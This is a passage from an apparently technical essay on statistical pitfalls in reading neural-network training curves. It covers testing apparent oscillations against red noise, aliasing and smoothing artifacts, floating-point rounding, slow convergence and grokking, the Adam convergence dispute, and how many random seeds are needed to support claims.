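A researcher can simulate this kind of noise and check whether the real curve has a stronger cycle than the simulated ones usually do.

1. Choose the range of periods in advance. For the invented experiment, it could run from 4 logged values (200 steps) to 50 (2,500 steps). The record has 24 waves in this range.
2. Drop the steep initial fall in the loss, fit a simple trend to the rest, such as a straight line, and subtract it.
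3. Fit the first-order model to what remains. This gives an estimate of ρ and of the size of the shocks. In short records the estimate of ρ tends to be too low, by about (1 + 3ρ)/n when the mean is also unknown, which is 0.037 here. The simulated curves will then have slightly weaker waves than they should.
4. Simulate 999 curves of the same length from the fitted model. Add the trend to each one, then remove it and refit ρ exactly as for the real curve.
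5. Compute the periodogram of every curve. The height at frequency f is

$$I(f) = \frac{1}{n}\left|\sum_{t=1}^{n} y_t\,e^{-2\pi i f t}\right|^2$$

6. Divide each height by the average height that the fitted noise model predicts at that frequency. Otherwise the slowest waves nearly always win. Record the highest value in the chosen range.
7. Count how many simulated curves have a peak at least as high as the real one. If k of the 999 do, the p-value is (k + 1)/1,000.

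The simulated peak may lie anywhere in the range, because the researcher would have accepted a peak anywhere there. Noise might have a 1% chance of reaching a given height at a single period fixed in advance. The chance that at least one of 24 independent waves reaches that height is 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 21%.

The comparison also has to use autocorrelated noise. At ρ = 0.9, a wave with three cycles in the record has on average 4.5 times the power it would have in independent noise of the same variance. Periodogram heights are roughly exponentially distributed, so a test against independent noise would give this wave a p-value of about e^(−4.5), or 0.01, even though it is typical of the autocorrelated noise.

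A small p-value means that the fitted noise model rarely produces such a peak. The peak could come from a sustained cycle, from momentum combined with minibatch noise, or from noise with several time scales, which is likely when a network has many directions of different curvature. A large p-value is also hard to interpret if the record covers only a few cycles, because even a real cycle may not stand out.

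### What quasars show about short records

Astronomers have studied this problem extensively in quasars, the bright centres of galaxies where gas falls into a very large black hole. A quasar's brightness varies irregularly, but a regular cycle could mean that two black holes are orbiting each other. In 2015 Graham and colleagues searched about 250,000 quasars and reported a 5.2-year period in one of them, PG 1302–102.

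Vaughan, Uttley and colleagues (2016), in *False periodicities in quasar time-domain surveys*, reanalysed 290 measurements of this quasar covering about eight years. The best-fitting sine wave had a period of 4.65 years, so the data contained fewer than two cycles. They compared the sine wave with a damped random walk, the continuous-time version of the first-order model above. The data favoured the random walk by a factor of more than 10⁶⁰, even though the curve looks smooth and regular, partly because its two maxima have different heights, which the sine wave cannot reproduce.

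They then simulated 100,000 records from each of two kinds of red noise, with the same gaps between observations as in the real data. About one or two in every thousand records passed their criteria for a periodic candidate. Most of these records covered 1.5 to 2.5 cycles of the false period, and the strongest false periods were close to the longest the search allowed. But real sine waves were easiest to recover at shorter periods. A best-fitting period near the upper end of the search range is therefore a warning sign in itself.

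The rate of phantom periods depended on the length of the noise's memory, the time over which its correlation falls to about 37%, relative to the length of the record. Phantom periods were most common when the memory was 200 to 400 days and the record was 10.6 years, or about 10 to 20 times the memory. Noise with a much shorter memory was practically independent from one observing season to the next and rarely formed smooth waves. Noise with a much longer memory mostly produced slow trends, though subtracting a trend then raised the rate of phantom periods. In the invented experiment, ρ = 0.9 means a memory of about 9.5 logged values, and the record is about 10.5 times as long, close to the range where Vaughan and colleagues found the most phantoms. Their rate of one or two per thousand does not carry over, because they used strict numerical criteria and a person judging a curve by eye would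 probably accept waves much more readily.

The rate depended heavily on the noise model. When the simulated noise had less fast variation relative to slow variation, the rate rose to about one in 200. When the simulations included measurement errors about four times too large, as Graham and colleagues' simulations had, the rate fell by more than a factor of ten because the extra scatter broke up the smooth waves. The same mistake is easy to make with training curves, for example by adding evaluation noise to simulated curves whose fitted shocks already include it.

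*Observational Signatures of Supermassive Black Hole Binaries* (2023) reports that, contrary to common belief, all the systematic searches it covers accounted for red noise by simulating a damped random walk. The paper still predicts many false detections among their roughly 250 candidates. Passing a test against one noise model is therefore weaker evidence of a cycle than it sounds.

In a preliminary check, Vaughan and colleagues found that even perfect sine waves were hard to tell from noise when the data covered fewer than two cycles, and fairly easy to tell at about five. The three humps in the invented experiment fall between these. They also cite William Press's 1978 warning that people readily see "three-cycle" periodicities in random series. Slow noise can produce a few humps in every run, so the invented researcher's three curves with three humps each may not be better evidence than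 one.

### Logging, smoothing and evaluation

The way a researcher records a curve can hide a real cycle or create a false one. A two-step oscillation, the usual sign of a step size that is too large, disappears from a log with an entry every 50 steps, because 50 is even and every entry falls on the same side of the swing.

Kumar (2024), in *GD doesn't make the cut*, gives an example of a cycle that infrequent logging could hide. The loss is the sum of the absolute values of two weights, so its slope stays the same size right up to the kink at zero. At a learning rate of 0.01, every step moves each weight by exactly 0.01. Starting from 0.5053, both weights reach 0.0053 at step 50 and then alternate between 0.0053 and −0.0047 forever. A log with an entry every 50 steps would show 0.5053 once and 0.0053 every time after that, which would look like perfect convergence.

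Sparse logging can also make a fast cycle look slow (aliasing). Suppose the loss has a real cycle of about 48.5 steps and is logged every 50 steps. It completes 1.03 cycles between entries, so each entry falls 3% of a cycle later than the last. Over 100 entries, the curve shows three broad humps, each more than 1,600 steps wide. Vaughan and colleagues had the same problem with yearly observing seasons, which produced so many good fits at periods of about a year or less that they had to exclude those fits. Researchers can avoid the problem in training runs, with little overhead, by logging every step for a few hundred consecutive steps at several points in the run. An odd logging interval would reveal a two-step cycle, but it could still misrepresent others.

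Smoothing creates waves out of independent noise, which is known as the Slutsky–Yule effect after the statisticians Eugen Slutsky and Udny Yule. Neighbouring values of a 10-point moving average share nine of their ten points, so their correlation is 0.9 even if the raw values are independent. An exponential moving average, a common choice for plotting training curves, has the form

$$s_t = a\,s_{t-1} + (1-a)\,y_t$$

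If the y values are independent noise around zero, this is the first-order model with ρ = a. Smoothing such noise with a factor of 0.9 therefore produces the same waves as the autocorrelated noise above.

Smoothing combined with trend removal is worse, because smoothing suppresses fast waves and trend removal suppresses slow ones, leaving a band of periods in between. For example, averaging neighbouring points ten times and then taking the difference between neighbours gives independent noise a dominant period of about ten points. Researchers should therefore run the periodogram test on the raw log, or apply the same smoothing to the simulated curves.

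A small evaluation set also adds scatter. If a model's true accuracy is 80% and each measurement uses 100 newly drawn questions, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 4 percentage points. Reusing the same questions removes part of this error, because a question that is always hard lowers every score equally. It doesn't remove the randomness from sampling a language model's answers.

### Oscillation around neutrality in a Llama model

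Northen and Wang (2026), in *Bioalignment*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on biology papers to see whether it would rate biological solutions to engineering problems more highly. Each of the 50 test prompts has three biological and three synthetic sources of ideas, and the model estimates each source's probability of success. The score is the average estimate for the biological sources minus the average for the synthetic ones.

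The score, measured every 100 steps, started at −0.141 and reached +0.063 by step 200. The paper describes the rest of the run, up to step 1,100, as "oscillation around neutrality". The ten checkpoints from step 200 onwards have a mean of +0.007 and a standard deviation of 0.036.

Ten independent random values would also go up and down a lot. Each value except the first and last has a 2/3 chance of being a peak or a trough, so such a series changes direction about five times. Northen and Wang used default sampling settings, so the same checkpoint can give different answers when it is evaluated again. Repeated evaluations would help show whether evaluation error is large enough to cause a standard deviation of 0.036, but they report none.

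Their other statistics allow a rough estimate. The base model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.112 across the 50 prompts, so their average has a standard error of 0.112/√50, or 0.016. The fine-tuned model's scores varied more. The reported effect size of 0.87 is the shift of 0.132 divided by a pooled standard deviation, which must then be about 0.152. This implies a standard deviation of about 0.18 for the fine-tuned model and a standard error of about 0.026. The two standard errors combine to 0.030 for the shift, close to the 0.031 implied by the reported t-statistic of 4.23.

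If the later checkpoints resemble that fine-tuned model, 0.026 is roughly an upper limit on the evaluation error. This is because every checkpoint is tested on the same 50 prompts, and lasting differences between prompts widen the spread across them without moving the average between checkpoints. Even if all of that spread came from random sampling, ten checkpoints would have a standard deviation of 0.036 or more about 4% of the time. However, step 200 is the top of the initial rise and may not belong to the plateau. Without it, the standard deviation falls to about 0.032, which noise would match or exceed about one time in seven.

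So evaluation error could explain most of the movement, and possibly all of it, but only if the lasting differences between prompts are small. Evaluating one saved checkpoint ten times would settle this. If the repeats also vary by about 0.03, the movement can be explained without any change in the model. If they vary much less, the model's behaviour did change between checkpoints, but ten points at intervals of 100 steps can't show whether that change was a cycle or fluctuation from minibatch training.

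There is also little reason to think that training pulls the score towards zero. The model learned to predict text about biology, and nothing in that objective makes a score of zero special. Runs on half or more of the training text ended between +0.029 and +0.041, and a run on question-and-answer data alone reached +0.102. Northen and Wang also list two results, +0.028 and +0.082, for what they label the default set-up on the full text. They differ by more than the standard deviation of the supposed oscillation. Retraining, evaluation error or an unlisted difference in settings could explain the gap.

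Northen and Wang's argument depends little on the word "oscillation". They conclude that the model stabilises near neutrality, and they warn that single checkpoints are variable. The data support this warning better than they support the term "oscillation".

### Bands 10⁻¹⁴ apart

Full-batch training removes minibatch noise but not rounding, because a computer stores each number with a limited number of digits.

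Kumar reports an oscillation so small that rounding error is an obvious possible cause. The network has one layer with 500 weights and a ReLU output, which replaces negative values with zero. All 5,000 targets are negative, so the best the network can do is output zero. A small penalty on the sum of the absolute weights (their 1-norm) makes zero weights the only minimum. Training uses full batches and lowers the learning rate whenever the loss rises. Over the last 1,000 of 6,000 steps, the loss stayed at 4461.786221675728 while the norm moved between two bands about 10⁻¹⁴ apart. Kumar writes that the norm keeps moving this way indefinitely.

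He argues against rounding on the grounds that the calculation used double precision and the bands stayed separate. This doesn't rule out rounding, because the spacing between doubles grows with their size. Between 2ᵏ and 2ᵏ⁺¹, neighbouring doubles are 2ᵏ⁻⁵² apart. For a norm between 64 and 128, this is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the two bands could be neighbouring doubles. For a norm close to zero, the spacing is far smaller and the gap would be real.

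The published code makes the second case much more likely. With all weights at zero, the loss is the sum of the squared targets, which the code draws uniformly between −0.99 and −0.9. This sum should be about 4,468.5, with a standard deviation of 3.5, and the final loss is within two standard deviations of 4,468.5. A norm of 64 or more would make many outputs positive and typically add thousands to the loss. So the norm must be close to zero, and Kumar is probably right that the weights really moved.

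The identical loss values do not establish that the true loss never rose. Double-precision numbers near 4,462 are about 9 × 10⁻¹³ apart, so rounding can hide smaller changes in the loss. The penalty is 0.001 times the norm, so a change of 10⁻¹⁴ in the norm changes the penalty by only 10⁻¹⁷. The errors on the 5,000 examples could also change by too little to register.

Rounding matters because the learning rate falls only when the computed loss rises. Once changes in the loss are too small to register, the learning rate stays where it is and the weights can keep jumping across the kink in steps of the same length. With more digits, the computed loss might have risen more times, which would have lowered the learning rate further, and the bands might have shrunk towards zero. Kumar's proof for the absolute-value loss is unaffected, since it assumes a constant learning rate. But in the ReLU experiment,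 rounding may keep the oscillation going, even if it does not create the gap.

A small change to the code would test this: computing the loss minus the sum of the squared targets. For an output u and target y, this difference is u² − 2uy, plus the penalty. These terms are all close to zero, where double-precision numbers are very closely spaced, so the code could detect rises that are lost to rounding in the full loss of about 4,462.

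## How long a run must be

A run that has not converged by its last step may still converge later. Statisticians call this a censored observation because the event had not happened when observation ended, and if it happens at all, it happens later. For example, a patient who is alive at the end of a five-year trial is recorded as having survived at least five years. Similarly, a researcher who sees no convergence in 5,000 steps can't conclude from that run that training never converges.

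How much 5,000 steps can reveal depends on how fast the network settles. On a quadratic loss, this is easy to calculate.

### Slow decay

On the quadratic ½λx², with its factor of 1 − ηλ per step, the decay time is the number of steps in which the distance from the minimum shrinks by a factor of e, or about 2.7:

$$\tau = \frac{-1}{\ln|1-\eta\lambda|}$$

This is about 1/(ηλ) when ηλ is close to 0, and about 1/(2 − ηλ) when ηλ is just below 2.

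With a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of 0.001, the decay time is 100,000 steps. A run of 5,000 steps removes only about 5% of the error, and removing 99% takes about 460,000 steps. Over the shorter run, the loss curve looks almost flat, so an observer might report that training has converged or that it is stuck.

With the same learning rate and a curvature of 199.9, each step multiplies the weight by −0.999. The oscillation loses only 18% of its amplitude in the first 200 steps, so it looks permanent in a plot of that length. The amplitude halves every 693 steps, and less than 1% of it remains by step 5,000.

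One network can contain both directions, and a smaller learning rate does not speed up decay along the slow one. Stability requires η < 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest curvature. The decay time along the flattest direction, with curvature λ_min, therefore always exceeds λ_max/(2λ_min), which is about 100,000 steps here.

Some decays have no fixed decay time. On the loss x⁴/4, with a learning rate of 0.01 and a starting weight of 1, the weight reaches 0.1 after about 5,000 steps and 0.01 after about 500,000. A decay time estimated from the early part of such a run would be far too short.

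### Choosing a horizon and extending it

The researcher should set the length of the runs before starting the first one. Otherwise they may be tempted to stop when the curve looks interesting, and a run that ends during a temporary rise supports a different conclusion from one that ends in a calm stretch. They should also define convergence in advance, including how long the measured quantity must stay settled. In *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, a network with ten hidden units learned to classify iris flowers through full-batch gradient descent. At a learning rate of 5, its loss sometimes settled at a small value and later jumped back up.

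A run's length is more informative when reported in cycles and decay times than in steps. The invented runs cover about three humps of roughly 1,700 steps each. If the slowest direction that matters has a curvature of 0.001 and the learning rate is 0.01, they cover about one twentieth of a decay time.

The decay time can come from measured curvatures or from the oscillation itself. In the example with the factor −0.999, the 200 plotted values look permanent to the eye, but without noise the ratio of any two successive swings gives the decay rate exactly. With noise, the researcher can fit a line to the logarithm of the amplitude,

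$$\ln A_k = a + b\,k$$

where A_k is the height of cycle k from trough to peak. The swings shrink if b is negative and grow if it is positive.

Suppose the three humps in one of the invented runs have heights of 0.30, 0.26 and 0.24. They seem to be dying out, and the fitted slope of the natural log of height is −0.11, a loss of about 11% per hump. But with only three points, the 95% interval for the slope runs from −0.34 to 0.12, so the humps could be doing anything from shrinking by 29% each time to growing by 13%. Ten humps with the same slope and scatter would narrow the interval to between −0.118 and −0.105.

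An interval for the decay rate that contains zero does not show that an oscillation is permanent. If the interval runs from −0.01 to 0.01 per cycle, the swings could still halve every 69 cycles, and the data rule out only faster decay. Noise also biases the fit, because its own peaks and troughs stop the measured amplitude from falling once the true swings are as small as the noise. The fit should leave out the part of the record where this happens or include a term for the noise.

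Extending the run is the simplest check, but it has to become several times longer. In the −0.999 example, the amplitude is 82% of its starting value after 200 steps, 67% after 400 and 14% after 2,000. The extension should start from a checkpoint that includes the optimiser's running averages, since resetting them changes the experiment. If the amplitude is still at least 90% of its initial value after 50,000 steps, any exponential decay must have a decay time of at least about 475,000 steps. Reporting that bound is much more useful than claiming that the oscillation never decays.

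With many runs, some converge and others do not, and the average convergence time of the successful ones leaves out the slowest. A survival curve uses them all. It estimates the share S(t) of runs that have not converged by step t:

$$S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here d_i is the number of runs that converge at step t_i, and n_i is the number still unconverged and under observation just before that step.

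Suppose the invented researcher plans to train ten new networks for 50,000 steps each. Four converge, at steps 8,000, 12,000, 20,000 and 31,000. Power cuts end one run at step 15,000 and two at step 25,000. The other three reach step 50,000 without converging. The curve falls to 0.9, 0.8, 0.69 and then 0.51, so an estimated 51% of runs remain unconverged at step 50,000. Counting the interrupted runs as unconverged would give 60%, and leaving them out would give 43%.

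This estimate assumes that the interruptions had nothing to do with how the runs were going, so it fails if the researcher stops runs because they look hopeless. Unlike an interrupted run, a run whose loss diverges to infinity has no later chance to converge, and it should stay in the count as unconverged. The invented curve is flat from step 31,000 to its end, but the last three runs could still converge at step 60,000.

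### Grokking

In 2022, Power and colleagues reported that a network trained on a small task, such as modular arithmetic (arithmetic on a clock face), can learn its training examples perfectly and still fail on new ones for a long time. Its test accuracy then rises, often suddenly, to nearly 100%. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) is one of several recent papers on why this delay, known as grokking, is so long. A researcher who stopped the run during the delay could correctly report that the network had not generalised within the horizon, but would be wrong to report that it never generalises.

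Only some measurements show the plateau. Farid notes in a review of this work that measures of the network's internal circuits improve steadily before test accuracy jumps. A flat accuracy curve is therefore weak evidence that a network has settled, especially if its weights or test loss are still changing.

*A Stochastic–Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking* (2026) offers a geometric explanation for the delay before generalisation. The initial weights lie on a thin spherical shell. This shell surrounds a second shell of solutions that memorise the training examples, which surrounds a compact core of solutions that generalise. Training stays near the memorising solutions for a long time before it escapes to the core, where a balance between the pull of the loss and random motion keeps it. The theory treats the delay as a stopping time, which is when a random process first reaches a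 given set. Under this theory, the delay can vary between seeds, so a survival curve is a natural way to report it.

Weights can shrink very slowly under weight decay alone. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay coefficient of 0.01, halving them takes about 69,000 steps.

Other explanations give more weight to the task and the size of the network. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats grokking as a competition between the time a network needs to memorise and the time it needs to generalise, and studies whether these times predict the model size at which grokking begins. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which more training data shortened the delay. A run length that was sufficient in one published experiment may therefore be too short after a modest change to the set-up.

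Plateaus can also arise without noise or weight decay. Farid describes how a trajectory slows down where a pair of stationary points has just disappeared, an effect known as a ghost. For example, on the loss −(μx + x³/3) with a small positive μ, gradient descent moves x by η(μ + x²) per step, so it never stops but is very slow near zero. Passing through this region takes about π/(η√μ) steps. With a learning rate of 0.01, that is about 3,100 steps for μ = 0.01 and 31,000 for μ = 0.0001. With the smaller μ, a run that starts at x = 0 still has a gradient below 0.0002 after 5,000 steps, which is small enough to pass many convergence tests.

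### When a program repeats itself exactly

A deterministic run that returns to exactly the same state must cycle forever, so a finite record of such a return can support an asymptotic claim. The full state includes the weights, the optimiser's memory, the position in the learning-rate schedule and in the data order, and the state of the random number generator. All of these must match their earlier values bit for bit.

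Checking whether the program has entered a cycle takes little memory. The researcher keeps one saved state, replaces it at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and compares every new state with it. If the program has entered a cycle, a new state will eventually match the saved one.

Checking for an exact repeat of the training state works best for full-batch runs or runs with a fixed data order. A common random number generator, the Mersenne Twister, repeats only after 2¹⁹⁹³⁷ − 1 draws, so a run that uses it to choose minibatches will not return to the same state in practice. A learning rate that falls at every step also prevents an exact repeat. Adam's step counter changes at every step too, but in double precision it stops affecting the updates after about 37,400 steps. Adam uses the step number t to correct its running averages by factors such as 1 − 0.999ᵗ, which by then round to exactly 1.

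A near repeat is much weaker evidence. In the iris experiment at a learning rate of 5, the loss at times moved among three narrow regions, often about a millionth wide, and drifted steadily within each. These stretches alternated with irregular ones. A log rounded to five decimal places could have shown a perfect cycle of three values shortly before the pattern broke down. Farid's recurrence plots, which mark when a state returns to within a chosen distance of an earlier one, can reveal such patterns but cannot show that they will last.

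An exact repeat also proves only how the program behaves, including its rounding. On the loss e^(−w) from the first section, the weight grows forever in exact arithmetic. In single precision with a learning rate of 0.01, it stops near 9.95 after about two million steps, because the updates become too small to change the stored number. Any deterministic program with finite memory must eventually repeat a state, but 1,000 weights of 32 bits each have 2³²⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so this guarantee is of no practical interest, unlike an actual repeat after two steps or two thousand.

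### Proofs, and the dispute over Adam

A proof can cover infinitely many steps, but its conclusion may be narrower than a short summary suggests. The best-known example concerns Adam, whose settings β₁ and β₂ control how long past gradients and past squared gradients affect its updates. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) proved that Adam can fail on a very simple problem.

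"On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond" gives an example with one weight x, confined to the range from −1 to 1, and three losses that training uses in turn: Cx, −x and −x, where C is greater than 2. For C = 3, the losses add up to x, so the best weight is −1. Plain gradient descent with learning rate η moves x down by 3η and then up by η twice, so x moves toward −1 overall.

Adam with β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1 divides each step by √v, where v is a running average of the squared gradient. Because v is largest just after the steep loss, Adam shrinks the step for that loss most. Once v has settled into a repeating pattern, x moves down by 1.05η, then up by 0.76η and 0.97η. So x increases by 0.68η every three steps until it reaches +1, the worst point in the range.

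With a learning rate that falls like 1/√t, as in the proof, the weight converges to +1, which is the wrong point. This "non-convergence" result is therefore not evidence that Adam oscillates.

Reddi and colleagues also proved that for any fixed β₁ and β₂ with β₁ < √β₂, there is a problem on which Adam's average loss stays above the best achievable. This contradicted Kingma and Ba's 2015 paper introducing Adam, which claimed to prove convergence. Their proof wrongly assumed that Adam's effective step size never grows.

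The usual settings of 0.9 and 0.999 satisfy β₁ < √β₂, yet Adam trains most large language models. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, explain the discrepancy by the order in which one chooses the problem and the settings. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues of the earlier sections.) They first published the argument in *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2022). The two results have this form:

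- For all settings with β₁ < √β₂, there is a problem on which Adam fails.
- For every problem of a broad class, there are settings with which Adam converges.

Adam can fail on some problem for every fixed β₂ below 1 and still succeed on any given problem once β₂ is large enough. In the example with slopes 3, −1 and −1 and β₁ = 0, the drift changes direction at a β₂ of about 0.47. Above that value, Adam moves toward the minimum at −1. The theorem gives a similar threshold for whole classes of problems, and that threshold moves closer to 1 as the number of minibatches grows.

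*On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) showed that for any β₁ and β₂ from 0 up to but not including 1, someone who knows the settings can still choose a new problem on which Adam ends up at the wrong point. This result does not require β₁ < √β₂. The paper replaces the slope of 3 with 2 + δ, where δ is a small number that depends on the settings. For settings of 0.9 and 0.999, its formulas require δ to be below about 0.00005. The average loss then exceeds the best possible by only 2δ/3, or less than 0.00004 per step.

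The order of choice also matters for the learning rate. *Divergence of the ADAM algorithm with fixed-stepsize* (2023) constructs a smooth function whose gradient has size 1 at every point Adam visits. A simple version of the idea is the wave −(η/2π) sin(2πx/η), whose slope is −1 at every multiple of η. Starting from zero, plain gradient descent with learning rate η moves right by exactly η at each step, so it always lands on the same slope and keeps moving right forever. But the wave is built for that one learning rate, and gradient descent converges on it with any learning rate below η/π.

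The positive result also uses "converges" in a limited sense. Zhang and colleagues use a learning rate that falls like 1/√k, where k is the step number. Their guarantee covers the smallest expected gradient among the first T steps, which may not occur at the last step. If the minibatch gradients do not all vanish at the same weights, Adam is guaranteed only to come close to a stationary point, and how close depends on β₂. They tested 2,500 combinations of β₁ and β₂ on each of two image data sets and found that the error was small for almost every β₁ when β₂ was large.

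They also proved that Adam can diverge to infinity when β₂ is small. Heilman and Mohanty found gaps in this proof, including an example function that is discontinuous except in one special case. They consider the gaps fixable, and their criticism does not concern the convergence theorem.

*Non-convergence of Adam and other adaptive stochastic gradient descent optimization methods* (Dereich, Graeber and Jentzen, 2024) proves for a class of problems with persistent minibatch noise that if the learning rate does not fall towards zero, Adam's weights do not converge to any point, even one that differs from run to run. The same holds for plain SGD with such noise, as the noise floor implied. Neither result shows that the humps in the invented experiment continue, because weights that only fluctuate at random also never settle.

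## How many runs are needed, and which ones are shown

A longer run gives more information about one network. But a claim about how often a pattern occurs is about the share of runs that show it, so each run counts once, however long it is.

### One run, one observation

A thousand checkpoints from one run can make it nearly certain whether that run oscillates. But they all share the same initial weights and data order, so they can't show how often runs with other seeds would oscillate.

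This also applies to measurements such as the average height of the humps in a loss curve. Suppose that this height differs between runs with a standard deviation of σ_b, and that each measurement within a run scatters around the run's own value with a standard deviation of σ_w. The average over n runs with m independent measurements each has a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm}$$

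More measurements per run shrink only the second term. If both standard deviations are 0.1, one run with 1,000 measurements gives a standard error of 0.10. Ten runs with ten measurements each give 0.033 from a tenth of the data. (Autocorrelation within a run makes the second term larger than this.)

Pseudoreplication is the mistake of counting related measurements as independent. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, gives the example of a simulated network that delivers a million data packets in one run. The researcher has observed one experimental unit a million times. Krishnamachari recommends reducing each run to one number and doing all further statistics on those numbers.

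Each run needs a different seed, because repeating a fully deterministic program with the same seed produces the same run, and ten such repeats count as one. If the researcher keeps the initial weights and changes only the data order, the runs show how much the data order matters, but not whether the result holds for other initial weights.

### When every run shows the pattern

Suppose a pattern occurs in a share p of all possible runs of a setup. If the researcher picks n seeds without regard to their outcomes, all n runs show the pattern with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.3 and three runs, this is only 2.7%, so three out of three would be surprising. The one-sided 95% lower limit is the value of p at which the probability is exactly 5%:

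$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

By the same argument, if none of the n runs shows the pattern, its share could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs | Lower limit if all show the pattern | Upper limit if none does |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 63% |
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 20 | 86% | 14% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |

The three runs of the invented experiment therefore support the claim that at least 37% of runs have such humps, provided that the researcher trained no others. Saying that at least 95% of runs have them takes 59 runs without an exception. (A two-sided interval uses 0.025 in place of 0.05, which lowers the limit for three runs to 29%.)

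If nine out of ten runs show the pattern instead of all ten, the lower limit falls from 74% to 61%. An experiment with only a few runs is also likely to miss exceptions. If a pattern occurs in 10% of runs, there is a 73% chance that none of three runs will show it.

All three of Farid's seeds alternated at each of the smallest learning rates, which is compatible with any true share of alternating seeds above 37%. Farid used the same three data sets and sets of initial weights at each of these learning rates, so the runs do not amount to dozens of independent observations.

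### Counting runs under two conditions

Suppose the invented researcher trains three more networks at a lower learning rate, and none of them has humps. If the learning rate made no difference, any three of the six runs were equally likely to be the ones with humps. There are 20 ways to choose three runs out of six, and two of them put all the humps in one condition, so a result this extreme has a probability of 2/20, or 0.10.

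With three runs per condition, the smallest two-sided p-value Fisher's exact test can give is 0.10, so even a perfect separation misses the usual threshold of 0.05. With four runs per condition, a perfect separation (four out of four against none out of four) gives 0.029, but a single exception in either group raises this to 0.14. With five, a perfect separation gives 0.008, and one exception still leaves 0.048. Five runs per condition are therefore a much safer plan than four.

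The more familiar chi-squared test gives a p-value of 0.014 for three runs against three, about a seventh of the exact value, because it relies on an approximation for large counts. Krishnamachari recommends Fisher's test when the expected count in any cell of the table is below five, and here every expected count is 1.5.

### Comparing sizes

A yes-or-no count discards information if the researcher can measure the size of the swings. Welch's t-test is the usual way to compare the average size in two groups. It divides the difference between the averages by its standard error and does not assume that both groups vary equally. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to choose the number of runs for this test. Its examples come from reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to collect rewards, but the calculation is the same for any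 score with one value per run.

1. Train a few networks under each condition and calculate the standard deviations s₁ and s₂ between runs.
2. Choose the difference ε that the experiment should be able to detect, and the false-alarm rate α, usually 0.05.
3. For N runs per condition, divide ε by its standard error:

$$t_\varepsilon = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{(s_1^2+s_2^2)/N}}$$

4. Calculate the chance of missing the difference, β = F(t_α − t_ε). Here t_α is the value that the test statistic must exceed, and F is the cumulative t-distribution.
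5. Increase N until β is acceptable, often 0.2. The power of the test is 1 − β.

In their example, two versions of a learning algorithm, each run five times, had average scores of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. A one-sided test, which can detect a difference in only one direction, would miss a true difference of that size 51% of the time with five runs per version and 19% of the time with ten. By the same formula, a two-sided test would miss it 68% of the time with five runs and 31% with ten, and would need 13 runs per version to get below 20%.

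The example assumes that the difference in the first five runs is the true difference, which is risky because small samples often exaggerate differences. If the true difference were half as large, a comparison with ten runs per version would miss it about two times in three, even with the one-sided test. It is safer to set ε to the smallest difference that would matter for the claim.

The calculation also assumes independent runs, roughly bell-shaped score distributions and accurate standard deviations. Five runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. Colas and colleagues consider a case that needs 17 runs per group and show that a pilot of five can easily underestimate the spread so much that the formula gives only seven. They advise at least 20 runs in the pilot and more runs in the main experiment than the formula gives. For many small networks, these runs take little compute.

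In the invented experiment, suppose the average hump height varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. Detecting a drop of 0.05 with 80% power in a two-sided test takes about 17 runs per condition, while six are enough to detect a drop of 0.10.

### How much identical setups differ

The standard deviation between runs matters because runs with identical settings can look like different methods. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained ten networks to control a simulated running animal, using the same algorithm and settings and changing only the seed. They then split the runs at random into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two average curves looked like the results of different algorithms.

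The figure's caption gives t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016 for an "average 2-sample t-test across entire training distribution". This suggests that Henderson and colleagues compared the groups at many points along the curves and averaged the results. A single test of five runs against five could not give both numbers, because a t of −9.09 would then mean p ≈ 0.00002. Nearby points on a learning curve are also nearly the same measurement, so an average over them is not the p-value of any test of the ten runs. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and one of them always puts the five best final scores in one group and the five worst in the other. The demonstration proves that a misleading split can occur, but not how often.

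Colas and colleagues measured how often statistical tests find a difference between groups of runs when none exists. They repeatedly drew two groups at random from 42 runs of one algorithm and tested for a difference between them. With five runs per group, Welch's test gave a false positive somewhat more than 5% of the time. A test based on bootstrap intervals, which estimate uncertainty by resampling the observed runs, did so about 10% of the time. They therefore advise against the bootstrap test for fewer than 20 runs. In an earlier example, they also got a false positive (p = 0.031) when comparing two groups of five runs that used the same code.

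Image classifiers vary less between runs. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds, at 30 seconds per run. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points, but ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. Among 500 seeds with longer training, it ranged from 90.14% to 91.41%. Picard also fine-tuned three pre-trained networks on the much larger ImageNet dataset, with 50 seeds each. The best and worst runs differed by about half a percentage point, which Picard notes is enough to be taken for progress in that field.

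These extremes are about what a normal distribution would produce. For 10,000 values, the expected gap between the highest and lowest is 7.7 standard deviations, and Picard's gap was 7.9. For 500 values, the expected gap is 6.1, and Picard's was about 6.4. A reported best or worst run therefore means little unless the paper also gives the number of runs.

Picard concludes that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, tested this idea by training 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 for each of several training lengths and splitting the test images into halves. After 64 epochs, the quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other. Those runs had been lucky with particular images and were hardly better at classifying images in general.

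Jordan's explanation is that different runs get different borderline images right, almost independently from image to image. If run after run misclassifies image i with probability εᵢ, independent errors on n test images give the error rate a variance of

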